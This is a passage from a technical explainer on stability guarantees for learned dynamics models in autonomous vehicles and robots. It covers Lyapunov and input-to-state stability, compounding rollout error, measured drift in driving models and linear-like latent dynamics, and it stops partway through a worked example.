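# Stability guarantees for learned dynamics models in autonomous vehicles and robots

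## What stability means for a learned model of motion

A learned dynamics model is a neural network that predicts how a vehicle or robot will move next. It takes the machine's current state and the commands being applied, and returns either the state a moment later or the state's current rate of change. Planners use such models to compare manoeuvres before the vehicle carries one out, and simulators use them where hand-written equations of motion are inadequate.

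Engineers use "stability" to mean two properties of a learned model of motion. The first is that its predictions stay within limits as long as its inputs do, and the second is that a slight change in the inputs changes the predictions only slightly. For linear models with constant coefficients, one test on one matrix determines whether both properties hold. A neural network, however, can have the first property without the second.

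### A car, one step at a time

Take a car on a test track. Its state x(t) lists its forward speed, its sideways (lateral) velocity and its yaw rate, which is how fast the body turns about a vertical axis. The input u(t) holds the steering angle and the throttle. Time advances in steps of a tenth of a second, and the model is a function f, fitted to recorded drives, with

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)).

Applying f once to a measured state gives a one-step prediction. Predicting five seconds ahead requires applying f fifty times, with each output becoming the next input. The resulting sequence of predictions is called a rollout.

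Rollouts are much harder to get right than one-step predictions. *Deep networks for system identification* (Pillonetto, Aravkin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of neural networks that learn dynamic systems from measured inputs and outputs, writes out the recursion to show that after a few steps, earlier predictions have replaced every measured output among the network's inputs. Any error in those predictions then carries into later ones. The survey warns that predictions can diverge even when the one-step predictor is stable, because a one-step predictor gets a fresh measurement at every step, which keeps its errors from building up.

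One response is to train on rollouts as well. *A Probabilistic Lateral Motion Prediction Model with Improved Response Fidelity* (2026) does this for a network that corrects a physical model of a vehicle's sideways response. Each of four sampled predictions carries its own state forward, and the training loss includes the lateral-velocity error that accumulates. This should reduce drift over the horizon and the manoeuvres in the training data, but it gives no guarantee for longer horizons or unrecorded command sequences.

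Often the model does not receive a neat list of speeds at all, only camera images and other sensor data. An encoder network then compresses the data into an internal vector, the latent state z(t). A transition function moves z forward in time, and a decoder turns it back into something observable, such as a predicted image or position. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has this layout, with a further component that predicts rewards, so that a driving policy can practise on rollouts in latent space instead of on the road. Zeng and Dong (2026), in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, treat the latent representation as the common core of recent driving models of this kind. The equations are

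z(t+1) = f(z(t), u(t)) and y(t) = h(z(t)),

where h is the decoder and y its output. Most stability results concern the transition function f. The encoder, which sets the starting value of z, needs separate treatment.

### Settling at an equilibrium

A single number can stand in for the latent state in nearly everything that follows:

z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t) + u(t), with |u(t)| at most 1.

Here z stands for a scaled lateral velocity and u for the push from the steering. Each step multiplies z by 0.9 and adds u.

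An equilibrium is a state z* that does not change from one step to the next under a constant input u*, so z* = f(z*, u*). With no push, the equilibrium here is z* = 0, where the car runs straight. With a constant push of 0.5, the equilibrium is z* = 5, since 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5.

An equilibrium at zero is asymptotically stable if a state that starts near it stays near it and returns to it. Control theorists write both halves as one inequality,

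|z(t)| ≤ β(|z(0)|, t),

where β grows with the size of the initial state and fades to zero as time passes. At t = 0 the inequality limits the overshoot, and for large t it forces the return. If it holds from every starting state the stability is global. Exponential stability adds a rate:

|z(t)| ≤ κ λᵗ |z(0)|, with κ at least 1 and λ between 0 and 1.

The scalar system satisfies this with κ = 1 and λ = 0.9, so any initial disturbance shrinks by more than 90% in 22 unforced steps.

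A linear system z(t+1) = A z(t) with a constant matrix A is exponentially stable if every eigenvalue of A, the factor by which A scales the corresponding eigenvector, has magnitude below 1. Such a matrix is called Schur-stable. In continuous time, where the model gives a rate of change ż = A z, the system is exponentially stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, and the matrix is called Hurwitz-stable. Sampling the continuous system exactly every h seconds turns each eigenvalue λ into e^(λh), so a Hurwitz-stable matrix becomes a Schur-stable one. Approximate sampling may not preserve stability. With an eigenvalue of −30 per second and steps of 0.1 seconds, the simple rule "new state = old state + step × rate" multiplies the state by −2 at each step, so the rollout diverges even though the learned equation is stable.

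The constant κ deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the state of a stable system can grow substantially before it decays. The matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9) has both eigenvalues at 0.9 and is Schur-stable, yet a state that starts at (0, 1) grows to a length of about 19 around the tenth step before it decays. The eigenvalues of a constant linear system determine its long-run behavior, but not how large the state gets first. When a network supplies a different matrix at every step, this temporary growth can compound, so checking each matrix's eigenvalues is not enough to establish stability.

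A Lyapunov function proves stability without solving for the trajectory. It is a function V(z) that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falling at every step:

V(f(z)) − V(z) < 0 for every z other than the equilibrium.

A Lyapunov function V works like the energy of a marble that loses a little height on each pass through a bowl. For a global result, V must also grow without limit as z does, because otherwise z could move outward forever while V keeps falling. For the scalar system, V(z) = z² works because one unforced step changes it by 0.81z² − z² = −0.19z². For a matrix, the standard choice is V(z) = zᵀPz, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive for every nonzero z. AᵀPA − P must then be negative definite, meaning that zᵀ(AᵀPA − P)z is negative for every nonzero z. Such a P exists exactly when A is Schur-stable. In the two-dimensional example, squared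 length fails as a Lyapunov function because the length rises at first, but a P that weights some directions more than others succeeds.

### Inputs that keep coming

Asymptotic stability, as defined above, describes a system without inputs, but a moving car always has them. The oldest definition that accounts for inputs is bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stability, which requires that if |u(t)| never exceeds some limit M, then |y(t)| never exceeds some limit N. *A Condition for the L8-Stability of Feedback Systems*, a 1964 brief in the Bell System Technical Journal, described this property, when it holds from any initial state, as a frequent meaning of "stable" in automatic control.

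For the scalar system the limit takes one line of algebra. Unrolling the recursion gives

z(t) = 0.9ᵗ z(0) + u(t−1) + 0.9 u(t−2) + 0.81 u(t−3) + …

If every |u| is at most 1, the pushes add up to at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so z settles within |z| ≤ 10 wherever it starts. If the factor is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the system is still stable, but the limit becomes 100. If the factor is 1, there is no limit, because a constant push keeps adding to z, just as a constant speed keeps adding to a car's position.

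BIBO stability concerns only the output. If one coordinate of the latent state grows by 10% at every step and the decoder ignores it, the output can stay bounded while the latent state grows towards numerical overflow. *Learning Deep Input-Output Stable Dynamics* (2022) separates internal stability from input-output stability for this kind of reason, and extends Lyapunov-based methods from internal to input-output stability.

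Input-to-state stability, or ISS, covers the starting state and the inputs together. With ‖u‖ for the largest size that the input reaches, a system is ISS if

|z(t)| ≤ β(|z(0)|, t) + γ(‖u‖),

where β fades with time as before and γ, the gain, is a continuous increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The initial state matters early on; later only the size of the input does. For the scalar system the bound is |z(t)| ≤ 0.9ᵗ|z(0)| + 10‖u‖. There is a matching kind of Lyapunov function, one that may rise by an amount set by the input and otherwise falls. Here V = |z| works: it changes by at most −0.1|z| + |u| per step, and so must fall whenever |z| is more than ten times |u|. Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, reports that for continuous-time systems the existence of such a function is equivalent to ISS.

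Dashkovskiy (2025), in *Introduction to input-to-state stability*, considers several questions about how a system that is stable without inputs responds to bounded ones, including whether its state stays bounded and whether a small input produces a small state. The answer to each is yes for linear systems but no in general.

The standard counterexample, which Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, uses, has one state:

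ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)u.

With u = 0 this is ẋ = −x, and the state decays exponentially to zero from any starting point. With u held at 1, the rate of change is x² − x + 1, which is always positive and grows with the square of x, and from x = 0 the state reaches infinity after about 2.4 units of time. Even an input that shrinks to zero can make the state grow without bound. If u(t) = 1/√(2t + 2) and x starts at √2, the solution is x(t) = √(2t + 2). No experiment with u = 0 would reveal the problem, because the term that causes it is multiplied by u.

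Another of Sontag's examples, ẋ = −arctan(x) + u, fails more gradually. The restoring term pulls the state back toward zero, but its magnitude stays below π/2, about 1.57. A constant input of 2 exceeds it at every x, so the state grows without bound. Neural networks contain many functions that level off like this one.

### Bounded predictions can still jump

Input-to-state stability (ISS) limits how large the state can get, but two nearly identical inputs can still lead to very different states.

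Let g(u) be a step function, equal to 0 for u below 0.5 and to 1 from 0.5 upward. Its output never exceeds 1, so it is BIBO stable, and it jumps. Now feed the scalar system through it:

z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t) + g(u(t)).

The state still settles within |z| ≤ 10, and the system satisfies the ISS inequality with a gain of 20‖u‖, because g(u) is never more than twice |u|. Yet a steady input of 0.495 takes z to 0, while a steady input of 0.505 takes it to 10. In the original system, a sustained change of 0.01 in the input moves z by at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If u were a steering command, a planner comparing these two nearly identical manoeuvres would get very different predictions, both within the guaranteed bound.

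The original system meets both demands together because it is linear. If it is run twice, with inputs u₁ and u₂, the difference d = z₁ − z₂ obeys d(t+1) = 0.9 d(t) + u₁(t) − u₂(t), which is the same equation with input u₁ − u₂. A bound on the size of z is therefore also a bound on the gap between two runs. This argument holds for any linear time-invariant system, meaning one whose matrices do not change over time, as long as A is Schur-stable. It fails when f is nonlinear, because the difference of two solutions is then no longer a solution.

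Sensitivity therefore needs its own measures. The simplest is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which

|g(a) − g(b)| ≤ L|a − b| for all a and b.

The step function has no finite Lipschitz constant. But even a finite constant is a weak guarantee. If the jump is replaced by a steep ramp that rises from 0 at 0.495 to 1 at 0.505, g has Lipschitz constant 100, but z moves just as far as before. Lipschitz constants also multiply along a rollout. If one step can magnify a difference in the state by a factor of 1.1, fifty steps can magnify it by a factor of about 117.

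Incremental stability makes the demand on whole trajectories. In its full form, which control engineers call incremental ISS, it requires that for any two runs

|z₁(t) − z₂(t)| ≤ β(|z₁(0) − z₂(0)|, t) + γ(‖u₁ − u₂‖).

The effect of different starting points fades, and trajectories with similar inputs stay close. For the scalar system, β is 0.9ᵗ times the initial gap and γ is 10 times the difference in input. The system with the steep ramp also meets the definition, with a gain of 1,000. Sontag describes the ISS approach as concerned with whether a gain exists, not with its value. That is sensible for building a theory, but someone choosing between two steering commands needs to know the value.

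D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, point out that the incremental property implies ordinary ISS. If zero is an equilibrium under zero input, taking it as the second run turns the inequality above into the ISS bound. Without such an equilibrium, the implication can fail. For example, any two solutions of z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t) + t converge to each other, but all solutions grow without limit. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016), in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems*, make the general point that an incrementally stable system need not have any bounded solutions. So neither requirement implies the other, and a model of motion needs to meet both.

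Contraction is the condition that people most often check in practice. It requires the distance between any two trajectories with the same input to shrink exponentially:

|z₁(t) − z₂(t)| ≤ κ λᵗ |z₁(0) − z₂(0)|, with κ at least 1 and λ between 0 and 1.

For differentiable systems in discrete time, Tran and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to contraction in its usual technical form, which is a condition on the Jacobian J, the matrix of sensitivities of the next state to the present one. Distances may be measured using a weighting matrix Θ that varies with time and state. If Θ⁺ is the value of Θ one step later, the matrix F = Θ⁺ J Θ⁻¹ must satisfy FᵀF − I ≤ −μI for some positive μ, so that every small displacement, measured with Θ, shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. In the scalar case, J = 0.9 and Θ = 1, so F² − 1 = −0.19, the same number as in the Lyapunov calculation.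 Θ must also stay between fixed positive limits. Otherwise the unstable system z(t+1) = 2z(t) would satisfy the condition with a Θ that shrinks by a factor of four at each step, because the measured displacement would halve while the actual displacement doubled.

A recurrent network whose activation functions level off always has a bounded state, but two trajectories with identical inputs can still end far apart. In z(t+1) = tanh(2z(t) + u(t)), the state can never exceed 1 in size after the first step. With u = 0, a start at +0.001 ends near +0.96 and a start at −0.001 ends near −0.96. If the coefficient is 0.9 instead of 2, the two trajectories converge. D'Amico and colleagues give a test for this kind of stability in networks of the form z(t+1) = φ(A z(t) + B u(t)), where φ acts on each coordinate separately. Let Ã be A with each row multiplied by the Lipschitz constant of that coordinate's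 function. The network is incrementally ISS if some positive definite P makes ÃᵀPÃ − P negative definite and has no nonzero off-diagonal entries in the rows and columns of the nonlinear coordinates. This is the linear Lyapunov test with a restriction on P. Since tanh has Lipschitz constant 1, the test in the scalar case requires only that the coefficient be below 1 in size. The test is sufficient but not necessary, so some networks that fail it are still stable.

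The two requirements go back to Zames (1966), who looked for conditions that secure "boundedness and continuity" in feedback systems in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*. Pillonetto and colleagues apply them to deep networks: bounded inputs should give bounded outputs, and small changes in input should not cause large changes in output. They note that the stability of one particular equilibrium implies neither. They identify contraction and incremental stability as the properties that meet both requirements, which is right for models with an anchor of the kind described above. They also list autonomous driving among the applications where ISS and its incremental version are important requirements, but the one work they cite there is about predicting drivers' intentions, so this is weak evidence of what the industry requires. They acknowledge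 that both properties are hard to build into a model before fitting it.

### The model, the vehicle and the loop

"The system is stable" can refer to the learned model, the vehicle, or the loop that the vehicle forms with its controller. Each has different equations, so proving that one is stable does not prove that the others are.

A scalar system shows that feedback can destabilize a stable vehicle or stabilize an unstable one. Suppose a vehicle follows z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t) + u(t) and a model has learned this exactly, so both are stable. If a controller overreacts with u = −2z, the loop becomes z(t+1) = −1.1 z(t), and the car swings from side to side, with each swing 10% wider than the last. In contrast, a vehicle with z(t+1) = 1.05 z(t) + u(t) is unstable without control, so an accurate model of it must be unstable too. The mild feedback u = −0.15z stabilizes this vehicle by changing the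 loop to z(t+1) = 0.9 z(t).

A loop can also look stable until something disturbs it. Sontag starts from the unstable system ẋ = x + (x² + 1)u and chooses the feedback u = −2x/(x² + 1), which cancels the nonlinearity and leaves ẋ = −x. If the actuator adds an error d to the command, the loop becomes ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)d, the earlier example whose state explodes. Subtracting a further x in the feedback law changes the loop to ẋ = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)d. Both controllers pass a test without disturbances, but only the second makes the loop ISS, because its cubic term outweighs the disturbance.

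The same problem occurs in robots. Sontag describes an arm that can rotate and extend, with a standard controller that pulls it towards a reference position and damps its motion. If the reference is fixed, the arm settles there. But some bounded, moving references cause a nonlinear resonance in which the arm's state grows without bound.

A stable model can still help to stabilize a control loop. D'Amico and colleagues cite designs for model predictive control, in which a controller re-plans at every step using the model's rollouts, that ensure a stable loop if the recurrent network modelling the plant is incrementally ISS. Their own method can make the loop incrementally ISS even when the controlled system is not. The wording of these results suggests that the plant in them is the model, or something close to it. Real vehicles change as they take on passengers and their tyres wear. *Vehicle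 Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) simulates such changes by scaling the mass of a 1,100 kg car and its maximum steering angle to between half and one and a half times the values used in training. The trained network and any stability proof about it stay the same throughout, so whether the proof still applies to the car depends on how much the car now differs from the network's model of it.

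## Why an unconstrained deep network gives no stability guarantee

Engineers train an unconstrained network only to predict well, without restricting its weights or architecture to keep its rollouts bounded. Its rollouts can diverge even when its one-step error is tiny, because the size of that error does not determine whether the learned motion decays or grows.

Suppose a car's lateral velocity follows z(t+1) = 0.98 z(t), and the recorded drives cover values of z up to 0.25 in size. One network learns the coefficient 1.02 and another learns 0.94. Each has a one-step error of 0.04|z|, which is at most 0.01 in the data, so their one-step accuracy is the same. From z = 0.25, the true state falls to 0.09 in 50 steps, while the first network predicts 0.67 and the second predicts 0.01. After 200 steps, the first network predicts 13, although the true lateral velocity is almost zero.

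### How errors grow along a rollout

Let f be the true dynamics and f̂ the learned model, and give both the same starting state and the same commands. Let e be the largest one-step error, |f̂(z, u) − f(z, u)|, at any state that the rollout visits, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of f with respect to the state. Write d(k) for the gap after k steps between the predicted state ẑ and the true state z. Adding and subtracting f(ẑ, u) splits the next gap into two parts:

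d(k+1) ≤ |f̂(ẑ, u) − f(ẑ, u)| + |f(ẑ, u) − f(z, u)| ≤ e + L d(k).

The first part is the error that the model makes at this step. The second is the gap it already had, magnified by at most L. Since d(0) = 0, the gap is at most e after one step, e + Le after two, and in general

d(k) ≤ e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) = e(L^k − 1)/(L − 1).

For L = 1 the sum is simply ke. With e = 0.01, the bound takes these values:

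| Lipschitz constant L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When L = 0.9, the bound stays below 0.1 for rollouts of any length, but when L = 1.1, it exceeds a thousand times the one-step error within 50 steps.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a bound of this form to Asadi and colleagues (2018). Later versions differ in which Lipschitz constant they use. The proof in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the constant of the true dynamics, as above, so e must bound the model's error at the states it predicts, which may be far from any recorded drive. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) uses the constant of the learned model. Adding and subtracting f̂(z, u) instead gives the same formula with this constant, but e only has to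 bound the error along the true trajectory, where engineers can check it against recordings. They can also limit the learned model's constant by design, but not the car's.

An error in the starting state, such as one made by an encoder, adds the term L^k d(0), which *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry* (2026) includes in its proof.

### Why the bound is not a forecast

A rollout's error reaches the bound only if every step adds the largest possible error in the direction that later steps stretch most, and each of those steps stretches it by the full factor L. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) expresses the final error exactly as a sum of the one-step errors, each multiplied by the Jacobians of all later steps, with correction terms for curvature. These errors can cancel, and an error in a direction that the dynamics shrink will fade.

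Real errors can therefore grow much more slowly than L^k. For a humanoid robot, *BeJEPA* (2026) reports that the average error in the model's latent features grew roughly in proportion to time over 64 steps (1.28 seconds). But the predicted position and heading stayed close to the measured ones for only about the first 160 milliseconds, then drifted substantially.

The bound can also be falsely reassuring, because e is the maximum error and a training loss is an average. *What Do Latent Predictive Vehicle Representations Retain?* (2026) notes that, for vehicle models, a uniform bound on the error is a stronger assumption than a small mean test loss. A network with no error at 99 of 100 states and an error of 1 at the other has a mean error of 0.01. A rollout that passes through that state incurs the full error of 1, and later steps may magnify it.

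### Measured drift in driving and robot models

For cars, the drift can reach tens of metres. *Directional Pullback Regularization for Long-Horizon Rollout of Latent World Models* (Mishra, Moradipari and Ammar, 2026) trained small latent models on recorded car motion and rolled them out for 10 seconds, or 100 steps, on 2,000 held-out stretches of driving. The unconstrained model trained on single steps ended 80.6 m from the car's true position. Training on three-step rollouts did not help (84.2 m), but ten-step rollouts reduced the error to 23.0 m. Even then, the 95th percentile of the error in sideways velocity was 30 m/s, which is motorway speed, although a car barely moves sideways.

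Mishra and colleagues then penalized predicted sideways motion during training. The final error fell to 17.3 m for the ten-step model and 47.2 m for the one-step model. However, the one-step model now predicted that the car had almost stopped, with a median forward speed of 0.9 m/s instead of 16.3 m/s. They state that the penalty acts locally and does not by itself guarantee long-horizon accuracy or closed-loop stability.

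The model with the lowest one-step error can be the less accurate one over long horizons. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reproduced a robot world model and found that, on short test windows, the version trained on single steps was more accurate at one step than the version trained on rollouts. After 368 steps, its error was 5.9 times that of the rollout-trained version, and on one held-out pair of recordings it did worse than predicting the training average. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern on recordings from a real balancing unicycle robot. The models with the best one-step scores degraded or diverged over long horizons, while one model trained on 40-step rollouts stayed accurate for up to 700 steps.

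Rollout training does not always help, though. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) studies balancing a pole on a moving cart, a system that is unstable without control. The error of a model trained on several steps grew steadily unless its latent representation was also regularized. A one-step model with the same auxiliary objective stayed close to the true trajectory throughout.

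In their March 2026 survey of latent world models for driving, Zeng and Dong call compounding error a recurring failure. As a rollout lengthens, latent errors build up and the model drifts away from its training data, until images blur, objects vanish or vehicles move in impossible ways. The remedies they review include separate memories for moving and static parts of the scene, continuous latent states instead of discrete symbols, and training that reduces the mismatch between short clips and long rollouts. These measures can reduce drift, but none of them bounds it.

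According to the survey, common open-loop tests miss this problem because they reset the car to its recorded state at every time step, so the model never continues from its own mistakes. Zeng and Dong cite driving systems with comparable open-loop errors whose success rates in complex simulated city driving ranged from 20% to 100%.

### Some networks are bounded whatever they learn

Some ordinary deep networks are bounded-input, bounded-output (BIBO) stable. One example is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that uses learned gates to control what it keeps from one step to the next. Its hidden state is h = o tanh(c), where c is an internal memory and the gate o lies between 0 and 1. Every entry of h therefore lies between −1 and 1, whatever the weights and inputs are. If a linear decoder maps h to the output, the magnitude of each output is at most the sum of the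 absolute values of the decoder's weights plus a constant, so the network is BIBO stable even before training.

But a bound of this kind has little practical use. If a decoder computes lateral velocity from 256 hidden units with weights of size 0.5, the bound only keeps the predicted velocity below 128 m/s. This limit is the same for every steering input, so it does not show that the predicted motion settles when the driver stops steering. The memory c can also be far larger than the output. At each step the LSTM multiplies c by a forget gate and adds a term smaller than 1. If that gate can reach 0.999, c can approach 1,000 and may then take thousands of steps to decay.

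Saturation does not guarantee incremental stability either. The earlier example, z(t+1) = tanh(2z(t) + u(t)), is sensitive to its input as well as to its starting state. If it starts at −0.96 with u held at 0.53, it settles near −0.74. With u held at 0.54, it settles near +0.99. Both predictions stay within the limit of 1. Certain conditions on an LSTM's weights rule out such jumps, but ordinary training does not enforce them.

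Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) can lack even the trivial bound. A ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so its output has no upper limit. The one-unit recurrent network z(t+1) = max(0, 1.1 z(t) + u(t)), started at zero with a constant input of 0.01, reaches 11.6 after 50 steps and 1,378 after 100. These values match the bottom row of the table because the state sums the same series. If the true system is the same network without the input and the model wrongly adds 0.01 at each step, the rollout error equals the worst-case bound.

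Bounding each predicted change does not guarantee stability. Many models, including those of Mishra and colleagues, compute a change in the latent state and add it to the old state. The state can then grow without limit even if every change is small, as in the scalar system with a factor of 1.

### A penalty at the training samples leaves gaps

An obvious remedy is to choose a Lyapunov function V and penalize the network f̂ whenever its prediction raises V. The extra loss is the average of max(0, V(f̂(zᵢ)) − V(zᵢ)) over the training states z₁ to z_N. If training brings this loss to zero, V does not rise at any of the N samples, but it may still rise at states between them.

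Take samples at 0, ±0.1, ±0.2 and so on, with V(z) = z², and suppose the network has learned

f̂(z) = 0.9z + 0.05 sin(10πz).

The sine is zero at every sample, so the network matches the stable system 0.9z there and the penalty is zero. But the network maps z = 0.05 to 0.095, which more than triples V. Its slope at the origin is about 2.5, so the equilibrium is unstable even though it is one of the samples. A rollout from 0.01 settles near 0.094 instead of returning to zero.

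A Lipschitz constant can in principle close the gaps between samples. If V falls by at least m at a sample, and the change in V has Lipschitz constant K, then V falls at every state less than m/K from that sample. But the number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension. Placing one within 0.1 of every point, measured along each coordinate, takes 5 samples on a unit interval, 25 on a unit square, and about 5 × 10⁴⁴ in 64 dimensions, the size of the latent state that Mishra and colleagues use. Near the equilibrium, the argument fails for any number of samples because the fall in V shrinks to zero there. A drifting rollout also tends to move into regions where samples are sparse. Some methods avoid the problem by learning the dynamics of a system, such as a pendulum, together with a Lyapunov function that the architecture forces to fall at every state.

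### How much small input changes move driving predictions

Trajectory predictors forecast the paths of other road users from their recent motion and, usually, a map. A planner depends on these forecasts much as it depends on a model of the car's own response to steering. Researchers have measured sensitivity in driving most directly in these predictors.

In *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024) studied two trajectory predictors: Trajectron++, which encodes motion with LSTMs, and AgentFormer, which uses a transformer, an architecture based on learned attention between its inputs. They altered one kind of input at a time and measured the percentage increase in the average distance between predicted and actual positions. In the main experiment, changes to the vehicles' recent motion raised this error by an average of 17,200% for Trajectron++ and about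 12,600% for AgentFormer. These figures overstate the networks' sensitivity, partly because each change was half the input's range in the data, which for position means 40 m. Both predictors also use the current position and velocity as a starting point or offset for the forecast, so changing those inputs shifts the forecast directly, whatever the network has learned.

The test with small changes to the map image is more informative. Gibson and colleagues changed each image value by 1% of the full range, with the changes chosen to raise the error. The median increase in error was 17.8% for Trajectron++ and 17.3% for AgentFormer, and the largest increases were 12,800% and 213%. Percentages exaggerate the effect when the original error is small. In one AgentFormer example, an increase of 974% took the error from 0.097 m to 1.043 m. Still, the gap between median and maximum shows that the typical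 case is a poor guide to the worst one. Searches like this give only a lower limit on a network's sensitivity, because an untried change may raise the error more.

A model's accuracy on clean data does not show how sensitive it is to perturbations. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares several families of models trained on real intersection data. All had similarly low errors on clean inputs, but their errors differed when the inputs were deliberately perturbed.

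Ordinary noise can also make predictions much less accurate. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) tested five transformer-based predictors on Argoverse 2, a large collection of cleaned-up driving recordings. They added sensor noise that grew with distance, and larger position errors for objects the car knew about only through radio messages from other vehicles. The most robust of the five, DeMo++, produces six candidate paths, and on clean data the best of them was off by 0.61 m on average. Sensor noise alone raised this to 0.86 m, and radio position errors with a standard deviation of 2 m raised it to 2.46 m. Across the five models, error grew by a factor of up to six.

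Some of that loss is unavoidable because noise destroys information that any predictor needs, but most of it came from training on clean data. After Salehi and colleagues retrained DeMo++ and the most sensitive model on noisy recordings, errors stayed within about 1.2 times their clean values at the noise levels used in training, and within about 1.5 times at a standard deviation of 5 m. This is a large practical gain, but it was measured for one type of random noise and doesn't limit how much the models can respond to other input changes.

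### Fresh measurements can make up for a poor rollout

A vehicle rarely has to rely on a long rollout, because it measures its state many times a second. Each measurement replaces the model's accumulated error with the much smaller error of the sensors. In the table above, a model with L = 1.1 that restarts from a measurement every ten steps has an error of at most 0.16, whereas the error can reach 11.6 after 50 steps without a measurement.

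Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Forward and Reverse Tractor-Trailer Driving with Learned Vehicle Dynamics*, model a tractor-trailer with a plain network that has four hidden layers and no stability constraint. Reversing a trailer is unstable because a small angle at the hitch grows until the trailer folds against the tractor. The model was tested on one five-second reverse rollout in each of four simulated environments, without new measurements along the way. Its typical error in the hitch angle was between 79° and 101°, which makes the later part of the prediction worthless.

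Yet a controller using the same network completed 62 of 72 reverse runs, each 25 seconds long, compared with 41 for a hand-derived physical model. Nine of the ten failures were stalls and one was a jackknife. On a track with both snow and slopes, the controller completed only 10 of 18 reverse runs. Every 0.05 seconds, it simulates 500 command sequences over 3.25 seconds, combines them with most weight on the best, applies the first command and measures again. It probably succeeds because only the early part of each simulation needs to be good enough to rank the options. Chen and colleagues ran all of these tests in simulation, and the completed runs are evidence only about the conditions tested, because no proof covers others.

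A new measurement corrects the model's state, but it cannot undo a command that the vehicle has already carried out. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes error accumulation inside a model from the effect of a bad action, which changes the real state and therefore the next observation. It also points out that a decision can have consequences beyond the horizon over which the model is reliable. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² takes five seconds to stop, so the choice of when to brake depends on a five-second prediction, however often the sensors take measurements.

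Simulators and driving policies that train inside latent rollouts have no vehicle to measure, and errors can build up over each whole rollout. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) reports that small latent errors accumulate and can make policies worse, and lists long-horizon stability among the difficulties that still limit the use of world models in driving.

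## Lyapunov and bounded-output analysis of linear-like latent dynamics

A linear-like model predicts the next latent state by multiplying the current one by a matrix,

z(t+1) = A(t) z(t),

and a neural network supplies a new matrix A(t) at every step. The matrix can depend on the current state, on earlier states or on sensor data, so the predicted motion can be strongly nonlinear. But each step is still a matrix multiplication, which makes the tools of linear stability theory available for a learned model. Under the right conditions, these tools prove that every rollout stays bounded. They do not prove that predictions change gradually when the inputs do.

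*DynaNet* (Chen, Lu et al., 2019) uses this form to estimate and predict a car's motion from camera images. A recurrent network generates A(t) from earlier latent states. In one version, the network sets the distribution from which the model draws A(t).

### Writing a nonlinear model as a matrix times the state

Any continuously differentiable function f with f(0) = 0 has the form f(z) = A(z)z. To see why, follow the straight line from 0 to z. At a fraction s of the way along, the state is sz, and f changes at the rate J(sz)z, where J is the Jacobian of f. Adding up these changes gives

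f(z) = f(0) + ∫₀¹ J(sz) z ds = [∫₀¹ J(sz) ds] z.

The matrix in brackets, the average Jacobian along the line, is one choice of A(z). In one dimension it is f(z)/z. For the earlier network z(t+1) = tanh(2z(t)), it is tanh(2z)/z, which is close to 2 near zero and falls to 1 at z = 0.96, where the state stops changing.

Control engineers call this the state-dependent coefficient form. *State-Dependent Riccati Equation (SDRE) Control* (Çimen, 2008) surveys its use in missile autopilots, satellites and robots. At each instant, the controller treats A(z) as a constant matrix and solves a linear control problem. Çimen observes that successful applications have outpaced the theory.

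The condition f(0) = 0 is essential because a matrix times zero is zero. A car in a steady bend has a constant, nonzero lateral velocity and yaw rate, so the model must either measure the state from that equilibrium or add a bias. Drgoňa, Tuor and colleagues (2020), in *Dissipative Deep Neural Dynamical Systems*, show that every standard feedforward network has the form

f(z) = A\*(z)z + b\*(z).

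Replacing each activation function with a ratio times its input puts a network in the linear-like form f(z) = A\*z + b\*, where A\* and b\* depend on z. For example, tanh(x) equals λx with λ = tanh(x)/x. A network with one hidden unit, f(z) = w₂ tanh(w₁z + b₁) + b₂, then has A\* = w₂λw₁ and b\* = w₂λb₁ + b₂, with λ evaluated at x = w₁z + b₁. In a deeper network, A\* is a product of weight matrices and diagonal matrices of such ratios, and b\* collects the terms that come from the biases. This form does not guarantee stability, because even a network whose rollouts diverge can be written this way.

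### Different matrices can give the same prediction

The equation A(z)z = f(z) places n conditions on the n² entries of A(z), where n is the dimension of z. Liang and Lin (2013), in *Analysis of SDC matrices for successfully implementing the SDRE scheme*, give all the solutions at a nonzero state, which have n² − n free parameters. For a 64-dimensional latent state, A(z) has 4,096 entries and 4,032 free parameters.

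Take the two-dimensional model

f(z) = (0.5z₁ + z₁z₂, 0.5z₂).

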